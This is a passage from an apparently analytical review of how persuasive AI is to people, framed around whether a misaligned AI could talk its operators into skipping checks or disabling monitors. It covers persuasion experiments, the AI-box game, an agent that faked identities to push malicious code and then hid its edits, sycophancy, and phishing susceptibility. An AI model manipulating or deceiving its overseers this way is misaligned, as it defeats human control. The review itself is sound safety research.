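In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, an overlapping team (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive campaign updates. Conversations with the AI lasted seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

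The instructions that worked best on attitudes differed from those that worked best on actions. In the first petition experiment, an AI told to provide information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for an AI with other instructions. Yet the two had almost the same effect on signing, 12 and 13 points. The second experiment tested eight strategies, and providing information about the issue raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and building up from small commitments raised it by 20.6. An AI that could mix all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

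The evidence from these petition experiments that an AI's effects on attitudes and actions can be uncorrelated is weaker than it sounds. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions, but with so few points the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second experiment had only eight combinations. The direct comparison of strategies is more convincing.

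Attitudes changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. The AI seems to have got sympathisers to do something they were already inclined to do. This suggests that an AI trying to get a safety check skipped could look for an operator who already thinks the check is a waste of time and help her act on that opinion, and might not need to persuade anyone who believes in the check.

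Slowing the AI removed its lead in changing attitudes, where supplying a lot of information helps. Neither team tested whether slowing an AI also makes it worse at getting people to act, and the petition results give some reason to doubt that the effect would be as large.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The team had not preregistered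 this follow-up.

Most of the change wore off, though slightly less did after AI persuasion than after human persuasion. This is a little surprising, because long, fast messages give people less chance to think of objections, and attitudes adopted without much thought tend to be less stable. The remaining 1.9 points make it unlikely that participants were merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since few would keep that up for months.

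The decay of persuasive effects is more reassuring about elections than about the people who operate AI systems. A campaign needs voters to stay persuaded until polling day, but an AI that asks an operator to widen its permissions needs her to stay persuaded only until she does so. An AI that works with someone every day could also repeat its case before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

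### Arguing for false conclusions

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with quiz questions because a shift in attitude on a policy question, which usually has no correct answer, doesn't show that anyone was misled. Participants answered ten two-option questions, such as trivia and short-term forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Most chatted by text with a partner, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the participant chose the answer they were arguing for. Participants knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful.

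When the partner argued for the wrong answer, participants chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% of the time with a human. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong, so deception accounts for only part of these errors. Deception by Claude lowered accuracy by about 15 points, and deception by a human lowered it by about 8. Honest help from Claude raised accuracy by about 12 points, and honest help from a human raised it by about 8.

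A second model, DeepSeek v3, also misled people more often than humans did, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant. This comparison is less reliable because Liu and colleagues had to use the human persuaders from their earlier experiment.

Unlike the human persuaders, Claude became less effective as the quiz went on. It began about 13 points ahead of them and lost about 1 point with each question. Nearly all the decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. Participants who had confidently seen through one of its false arguments followed its advice 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Seeing through a human's false argument made no such difference. People can evidently learn to distrust an AI within a few minutes, but learning was unusually easy here because Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time. An operator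 would have far fewer chances to learn this from an AI that lied once in a thousand answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's advantage came partly from confident wording. Claude used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and people complied more with persuaders who used them. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that in their own data, the AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where the persuader is mainly claiming to know the answer, but it can't explain AI's advantage in general.

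Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested a more consequential kind of falsehood, conspiracy theories, in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions, and it almost never declined to argue for a conspiracy.

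On average, arguing for the truth had no advantage, but it more often produced very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

The third experiment comes closest to measuring the selective use of truth that an AI might use instead of lying. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. The model's effect when promoting a conspiracy dropped from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its effect when arguing against one hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory. When it did, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, although only about 6% of its claims across the experiment were clearly false. It could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context.

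The last experiment compared newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to deceive and argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points. This shows that a capable model can resist being used to mislead people. But the experiment tested only what models do when a human tells them to deceive, and a model that refuses such requests could still mislead people without being told to.

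Costello and colleagues found that the false beliefs were easy to correct. In the first experiment, participants learned afterwards that the AI had misled them, then had a second conversation that rebutted its false claims one by one. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Such a correction would help an operator only if someone discovered the deception before she acted on the false belief.

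People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model, and that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The posts were only an exercise, because the researchers thought it unethical to have people actually spread conspiracy theories. But the gap suggests that people can come to partly believe a claim and still hesitate to endorse it publicly.

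### Personal information

The experiments described so far gave the AI little or no information about the person it was talking to. The evidence that such information makes a persuader more effective is weak, although the previous section explained why it should help.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated a human or GPT-4 for about ten minutes on questions such as whether students should wear uniforms. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts had 81% higher odds of moving someone towards its side than a human without them. Excluding ties, it was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time. GPT-4 without the facts was not clearly better than a human, and having the facts did not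 make humans detectably more persuasive.

Showing that personal data make AI more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. Many people drew that conclusion from the result above, which came from a different comparison. The original article did report a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without the facts, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) attributed it to a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the facts raised the odds by 49%, with an interval from −3% to +128%. The experiment was too small to establish that the facts helped, though they may well have helped a lot.

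Other results conflict. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) mentions an experiment with 77,000 participants in which personalisation did not work, and another analysis in which it was the most effective strategy. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages to as many as nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages did no better than one good general message. The survey also points out that a persuader with personal information has more options than one without, so it is more useful to ask which kind of tailoring helps, and by how much, than whether tailoring helps at all.

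Age and party affiliation provide little information for tailoring arguments. An AI that had worked with an operator for a year would have information about which arguments she had accepted, what she worries about and when she is tired. None of these experiments gave an AI comparable details, so their mixed results are weak evidence about what an AI could do with them.

### Why some comparisons found no AI advantage

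*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, AI and humans were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

The meta-analysis and Hackenburg and colleagues largely studied different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The meta-analysis covers work available by May 2025. Of its 12 estimates, seven come from experiments in which people read a single message and couldn't reply, and five of those used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. In a single short message, an AI can't answer objections or provide information faster than a person can.

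GPT-4's result in the debates fits the same pattern. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. With this limit and no personal information, it was about as persuasive as they were. The slowed AI in the later experiment also tied with coached debaters. AI's clearest wins come from conversations that did not limit how much it could write.

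The meta-analysis can't confirm this explanation by itself. Its 12 estimates varied far more than chance would produce, but when Hölbling and colleagues looked at format alone, interactive conversations were not significantly better for AI than single messages. They were much better in a statistical model that also allowed for the topic and the AI system. However, that model fits five factors to 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may be overfitted. It also implies that GPT-3 persuades better than GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

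AI's lead over ordinary recruits was nearly twice its lead over elite debaters, so its measured advantage also depends on which people a study recruits. A result for one outcome may not carry over to another, as the petitions showed. A claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" means little unless it specifies which humans, what limits were placed on the AI, and whether the outcome required people to act.

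### How operators differ from the participants

The participants in all these experiments were volunteers, and most were paid for their attention, which makes them more like operators than like the general public. But they were easier targets than an operator would be, partly because they had little reason to resist. Nobody loses much by shifting ten points on a policy question, giving away 20 pence or getting a trivia question wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that signing a petition requires little of the signer and that the effects may not extend to more serious behaviour. An operator who disables a monitor could lose her job, and she knows in advance that she mustn't do it. No participant had the job of resisting the AI, a rule to follow or a colleague to consult, and most had no particular reason to expect manipulation.

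The experiments could also underestimate the danger. The AI and the participant were strangers, and most conversations ended within 15 minutes, so the AI had no time to become useful to the participant, learn her habits or earn her trust. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may be unusually open to persuasion by those they already know, and present this as a limit on AI's advantage over humans. But an AI that had become a trusted colleague would benefit from the same openness. The AI persuaders also had to make their case immediately, on a subject someone else had chosen, whereas an AI with its own aims could wait for a day when the operator was busy and the request looked routine.

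It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most. People in the quiz seem to have grown more sceptical of the AI over repeated encounters only because they kept catching it out. They might grow less sceptical of a reliable AI as they got used to it.

A better experiment would recruit people who do this work, give them a rule with real consequences, and have an AI try for months to get them to break it. It would be expensive and ethically difficult, and the failures that matter might be too rare to detect. If none of 300 operators gave in, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need to test about 3,000 operators and see no failures, and the result would apply only to the AI they had tested.

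## Evidence from role-play, real cases and everyday use

No experiment has tested real operators, so the best available evidence is less controlled. It comes from a game in which one player's only job is to refuse an AI's request, two well-documented cases of people dealing with real AI systems at work, figures on what happens to ordinary chatbot users, and some indications of whether AI persuasion has affected elections.

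### The AI-box experiment

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, was arguing with people who thought such an AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with its programmers, because they could always refuse to release it. He replied that the AI would make them want to release it, and he offered to play the AI himself. The other person would play the gatekeeper, who decides whether to release the AI, and would earn $10 for still refusing after at least two hours of typed conversation.

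Nathan Russell accepted Eliezer Yudkowsky's AI-box challenge in March 2002, and David McFadzean played for $20 that July. Both let Yudkowsky, who was playing the AI, out of the box, though both had said they couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds.

Yudkowsky wrote out the full rules only after the second game, though he says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may lie and use any argument, but can't offer the gatekeeper real rewards, such as money afterwards, or make real threats. He wins only if the gatekeeper willingly lets the AI out, so tricking her into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but she may drop out of character and may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. She can't consult anyone. If she asks to test one of the AI's claims, the AI player decides what the test shows.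 Neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

In some ways the gatekeeper has a harder job than a real operator. A real laboratory can run its own tests and require a second signature. An operator who wants a week to think can take one, whereas in the game the AI player can declare that the week has passed. But the gatekeeper knows exactly what her opponent wants, may have to hold out for only two hours, and doesn't lose by granting something smaller, even limited internet access that a real AI could use to escape.

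Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) describes three more games. These opponents seemed curious rather than convinced they would refuse, and they offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the other two. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

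He therefore won three times out of five. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% confidence interval for his true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The gatekeepers with thousands of dollars at stake held out more often than those with $10 or $20 at stake, but this could easily be chance. If three of five equally persuadable people give in, there is a 30% chance that the three include both of the first two.

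Other players seem to have done worse than Yudkowsky. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage had already lost once as the AI, and the title of a later 2013 post reports two more lost games. In a comment, Tuxedage wrote that AI players had won very few of the "many many" games so far and called an AI win "definitely the exception rather than the norm". Nobody recorded all the games, so the overall win rate for AI players is unknown, but it is probably far below Yudkowsky's.

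The gatekeeper who gave in to Tuxedage had played partly out of curiosity, because they couldn't imagine which arguments might work. When another reader later asked whether they still stood by the decision, the gatekeeper thought about it and said no. They described the lapse as more like a phase that lasted quite a while than purely a spur-of-the-moment decision. Such a phase would be long enough for an AI that needed only one irreversible action.

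Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and that seems right. There were few games, and the players were volunteers from a community that already took the dangers of AI seriously. One commenter on Tuxedage's games wondered whether such people are too ready to act on a clever argument. Releasing an imaginary AI also harms nobody, so a gatekeeper might give in for reasons that would not persuade them to release a real AI.

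The secrecy makes all this harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell why anyone gave in. Yudkowsky keeps the transcripts private because he thinks anyone who read one would say it wouldn't have worked on them. He has a point, since a persuader may choose an approach to suit one particular person. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested a partial remedy: other people could question the gatekeeper in public before the game. This would show how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was without revealing the game itself.

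Despite these objections, at least two people who were sure they would refuse gave in to another human within hours, so an operator's confidence that she can't be persuaded is weak evidence that she is right. A superintelligent AI could be expected to do better at the same game than a human player. However, the games that the persuader lost show that a gatekeeper can hold out against someone skilled and determined. Tuxedage thinks the gatekeeper should win by default.

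### An engineer and a software maintainer

Blake Lemoine's position was much closer to an operator's. He was a Google engineer testing a conversational AI called LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language, and in 2022 he concluded that it was sentient. Nitasha Tiku reported his story that June in the *Washington Post* article *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*. Lemoine took his claim to his managers, who investigated and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and published an edited transcript of his conversations with it. Google put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July.

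There is no evidence that LaMDA had a plan to win Lemoine over. A language model trained on human writing can talk fluently about its feelings if someone asks, and Lemoine's questions were leading. In the transcript, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient and asked if that was true, and LaMDA agreed. Its behavior is better described as sycophancy toward a receptive listener than as manipulation.

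Even so, Lemoine was employed to test an AI, took what he believed to be its side against his employer, and lost his job over it. The system was far weaker than those of 2026. We can't tell from this case how common this is, because we don't know how many of his colleagues had similarly long conversations and were unmoved. The case was also bound to become known because Lemoine argued openly and went to the press, whereas a tester who quietly gave an AI the benefit of the doubt on a safety report would attract no attention.

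In the other case, an AI did try to manipulate someone. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, went beyond the simulation and tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent looked into the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

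AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The 19 actions included misbehaviour other than manipulation, and most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so the 8% of runs with such actions shouldn't be read as a rate of manipulation.

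Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it did so in pursuit of the task. This was the first time AISI had seen an agent attempt social engineering (tricking or pressuring people into helping an attack) against real people. However, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault. AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional test.

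The refusal is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the maintainer had good reasons to be careful. Maintainers routinely review code from strangers, and this one could inspect the code instead of relying on what the supposed strangers said about it. An AI's operator may have only the AI's own account of what it did, and may have worked with that AI for months. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

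### Flattery, attachment and delusion in long use

Ordinary people now talk with chatbots for as long as Lemoine did, and companies can measure some of what happens to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these were about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

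OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and count because they are rare. The figures also can't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's illness. Schizophrenia alone affects about 1 in 300 people worldwide, according to the World Health Organization, whereas OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% is about 1 in 1,400. Everyone in OpenAI's count could have been ill already, but ChatGPT could also have made many of them worse, or made some ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

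In *Who's in Charge?*, a team led by researchers at Anthropic (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an AI to check about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation might lead someone to form distorted beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act out of line with their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, compared with about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. In some of the worst examples, Claude emphatically confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a special destiny.

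Severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. An operator who talks to an AI mostly about code and test results is probably less exposed than these averages suggest, unless the conversation turns personal.

Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for disempowerment, and in most cases they couldn't see what the user did next. They also found that users often helped create that potential, for example by asking Claude to tell them what to do and accepting the answer without argument. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential, and companies use such ratings to improve their models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company later said that giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed.

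Experiments provide better evidence about cause. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Participants who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. Because the researchers assigned the answers at random, sycophancy must have caused these differences. But they were shifts in judgement after a short exchange, and much milder than a delusion.

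The effects of months of use are harder to establish. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, but participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

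There is good evidence that flattery makes people more trusting and surer of their own views, but only suggestive evidence that chatbots create lasting attachment or false beliefs in people who wouldn't otherwise have had them. The effects of flattery alone are a concern for operators, because an operator with a theory about why a test failed may get enthusiastic agreement from the AI, become surer of the theory and trust the AI more afterwards.

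### The missing effects in elections

Elections should be a good place to see whether AI is as persuasive in the world as in experiments. Experiments on voters have produced large effects. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports studies in which a short conversation with a partisan chatbot moved supporters of Donald Trump almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. About one in 25 participants in the United States, and about one in ten in the other two countries, changed their answer when asked how they would vote that day. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, pointed out that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes.

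Tadepalli looked for such effects in the American midterms of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This argument is weaker than it looks. A polling error of four points can have many causes, and an effect of half a point in the other direction would be undetectable within it. AI-generated advertisements are also a poor test of persuasion in conversation, which is what the recent experiments have measured. Simon describes an experiment with more than 42,000 people in Britain in which conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

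Text messages are a closer match, because some campaigns used chatbots to hold conversations with voters. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those who replied stayed for an hour or more. Other figures are claims by Vector Political, a Democratic firm, about the chatbots it sells. It told reporters that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those go on for ten or more texts (Public Radio East, *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI*, 2026). In CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the firm says it sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. This rate may be lower than the 5–10% because one person can receive several texts.

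If those 35,000 conversations had worked as well as the American experiment and switched one voter in 25, they would have changed roughly 1,400 votes. Spread over all the firm's campaigns, in an election with tens of millions of voters, that is too few to notice in the results. The absence of a visible swing is good evidence that AI had little total influence on the midterms, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how persuasive a chatbot is to someone who talks to it.

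Covert influence operations have an even poorer record. Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report, from 2024, on groups that had used ChatGPT for propaganda. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread beyond their own accounts. Many of them used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models were much weaker then, and the report covers only operations that OpenAI caught, so it is less likely to include any that passed for genuine public opinion.

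Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, rates current AI as no more persuasive than the median professional because of modest visible effects like these. Linch is only moderately confident of this, and thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or hacking.

The rating is less useful here because it averages over many abilities. An AI that was mediocre at most of them but excellent at one-to-one conversation, which is what an operator faces, might get the same rating.

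### The covert experiment on Reddit

One experiment outside the laboratory points the other way. Without telling the forum's users, researchers in Zurich had accounts run by GPT-4o take part in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly credit replies that change their minds. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, and those ratings put it at about the 78th percentile.

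The accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash, so it never went through the checks that normally precede publication.

Linch considers the experiment unethical but more realistic for that reason, since an AI that wanted to manipulate people wouldn't follow a university's rules either. This is a fair point about the deception. The false identities probably gave the accounts an authority that an openly artificial speaker would have lacked, but the experiment had no comparison group of honest accounts, so nobody can say how much the false identities added.

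The experiment is less realistic in another respect, because people who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them and promised to read the replies. They have volunteered to be persuaded almost as much as paid participants in a laboratory have. The experiment therefore shows that AI persuasion can work outside the laboratory on people who are willing to listen, though the evidence from the midterms mostly shows that few people are willing.

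### Whether attention protects operators

Tadepalli and Simon both attribute the missing effects largely to a lack of attention. Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments trust the AI by default and may not hold their views very strongly. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks existing views are also hard to change.

Cost estimates support the point about attention. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. AI can write a persuasive message for almost nothing, so the total would have fallen much further if writing were the main expense.

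The evidence on trust is more mixed. According to Vanguard, researchers in the election studies told participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI, but it still shifted their views. Evidently, an AI can persuade people who know it is an AI, at least when they have no particular reason to think it hostile.

The content of an argument still matters once someone is listening. In the same studies, chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive, although participants gave them the same kind of attention. A campaign could test the whole explanation by sending a chatbot's messages to randomly chosen voters and comparing their behavior with that of other voters. If the few who replied shifted about as much as people in experiments, getting people's attention would be the main obstacle. If they hardly shifted, the experiments would be misleading for some other reason.

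Operators have little of this protection, because reading an AI's messages is their job. An operator who spends two hours of every working day reading and questioning an AI's output would spend 460 hours on it in a year of 230 working days. That is roughly 2,000 times as long as one of the 14-minute conversations in the experiments described earlier. Even the gatekeeper in the AI-box experiment can ignore the AI more easily. Tuxedage complained that Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message and look at Facebook, and proposed new rules to forbid it.

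Trust also builds more easily at work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who already rely on an AI will tend to accept a false claim from it, because the claim comes in the same helpful form as everything else the AI tells them. According to the post, such an AI would probably get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a longtime adviser, but not to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

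In the study that MIT Sloan describes, researchers recorded 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG as they used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's brands deserved investment. It is one of the few studies of professionals who had to engage with an AI's advice. The employees wrote 4,339 prompts, about 60 each, and often asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions. When they challenged it, GPT-4 tried to persuade them more forcefully. However, they had no reason to regard GPT-4 as an adversary, and the task did not require them to break any rules.

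Operators have other protections. Simon's point about settled views applies to them, since an operator who firmly believes she must never disable a monitor is much harder to persuade than a voter with a vague opinion about taxes. The maintainer in AISI's test had to deal with the proposed code and still refused, so people who are obliged to pay attention don't always give in. But most of an operator's decisions don't involve a rule she has firm views about. She may have no opinion on whether an odd line in a log is a harmless glitch, and the AI's explanation may be the only one she has time to read.

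## Which people are easier to influence

Blake Lemoine took an AI's side against his employer, while the open-source maintainer rejected an AI's code. A laboratory could test for differences like this when choosing operators if they come from stable traits, but testing would help much less if they come mainly from the topic, the moment and the persuader.

Suppose ten different scams each fool 5% of a company's staff. If susceptibility were purely a trait, the same 5% would fall for all ten, and a good test could find them. If it depended entirely on how well each scam fit each person, about 40% of staff would fall for at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An AI that can choose its approach could then manipulate many more people.

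Much of the evidence on which people are easier to influence comes from studies of phishing, in which someone sends a deceptive message to get a person to click a link, open a file or give up a password. Researchers can measure real behaviour by sending fake phishing emails to people who don't know they are in an experiment.

### Traits, messages and fit

Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed 48 papers in *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility*. On average, 21% of people did what the phishing email asked. The papers reported 140 tests of what affects susceptibility, and 116 of those concerned characteristics of the recipient, such as personality, age or knowledge. Sixty-seven of these 116 tests found no significant relationship, and six had mixed results. Results were contradictory for most of the characteristics that more than one team tested.

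Counting how many results were statistically significant makes weak relationships look like none. The median study had 248 participants, which gives it about a one in three chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. (A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means one perfectly predicts the other.) Many traits could therefore have small effects, but a large and consistent effect would probably have shown up.

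The choice of scam seems to matter much more. In one experiment, 0.3% of people fell for an email about a credit card and 37% fell for one about course registration. Across 39 such comparisons, the more successful scam fooled 5.9 times as many people as the less successful one. That ratio is inflated because Sommestad and Karlzén chose which scam to count as stronger after seeing the results, so even two equally good scams would usually produce a ratio above 1. But chance can't explain a gap as large as 0.3% to 37%.

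How easily someone is influenced depends partly on how well the message fits them, so the same person could be easier to fool on one day than on another. In one experiment, an email that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew fooled 72% of people, compared with 16% when it seemed to come from a stranger. In another, people found an email about a missed call more believable if they really had missed one.

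### What the questionnaires predict

In questionnaires, people describe themselves. For example, one persuasion scale, used in *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims*, includes the statement "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures".

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, built a broader measure, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale (StP-II), from existing questionnaires. Its 54 items cover ten tendencies, including self-control, sensation seeking, sensitivity to social pressure and need for cognition (roughly, how much someone enjoys effortful thinking). They then asked visitors to the BBC Future website whether they had come across each of ten kinds of scam in the past three years, how believable it had seemed, whether they had responded, and whether they had lost anything. The final sample had 6,609 people.

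The overall score had a correlation of 0.25 with how believable people found the scams. If both follow a bell curve, about 58% of people with above-average scores would also find the scams more believable than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Need for cognition alone was a weak predictor, with a one-point difference in the average answer changing the odds of finding a scam believable by about 15%.

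The scale was worse at predicting what people had done. Modic and colleagues measured fit with Nagelkerke's R², which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. The model for responding to a scam scored 0.07, even though it also included whether people had found a scam believable. The model for losing something scored 0.31, but it included whether people had responded, and few people lose money to a scam they ignore.

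All of this was reported by the participants themselves, who volunteered and of whom 71% were men and 76% had a degree. It also describes the past, so someone who lost money to a scam last year may now describe herself as easily influenced because of it.

Teunisse, Case and colleagues (2020) developed a shorter questionnaire, the 12-item Gullibility Scale, in *I should have known better*. It covers how easily people think they are persuaded and how badly they miss signs that someone is untrustworthy. To validate it, they gave it to scam victims and members of the Skeptics Society. Almost any relevant scale would separate groups this different, but telling apart two ordinary job applicants is much harder.

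George, Teunisse and Case (2020) ran a better test in *Gotcha! Behavioural validation of the Gullibility Scale*. They gave the scale to 219 psychology students and sent them simulated phishing emails six weeks later. Students who clicked had scored significantly higher than those who didn't. The test measured real behaviour, and the clicking can't have influenced the answers because it came after the questionnaire.

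However, a statistically significant difference between two averages can be too small to identify individuals. If a fifth of the students had clicked, for example, a difference of a third of a standard deviation would have reached significance. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen clicker would outscore a randomly chosen non-clicker only about 59% of the time.

*Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study in China, used the same scale to compare 409 students who reported having been defrauded with 409 randomly chosen people who had not. People who scored higher on gullibility had higher odds of having been defrauded (odds ratio 2.57, interval 1.85 to 3.56, where 1 would mean no relationship). Those who scored higher on "truth-seeking", part of a critical-thinking questionnaire, had lower odds (0.52). These relationships are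 fairly strong, but the victims answered after the fraud, when they had good reason to think themselves gullible.

Victims also had poorer self-control, but this no longer clearly distinguished them from non-victims once the analysis accounted for the other traits. Similarly, Modic and colleagues found that self-control helped predict whether people believed a scam, but not whether they responded to it or lost anything.

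### Personality

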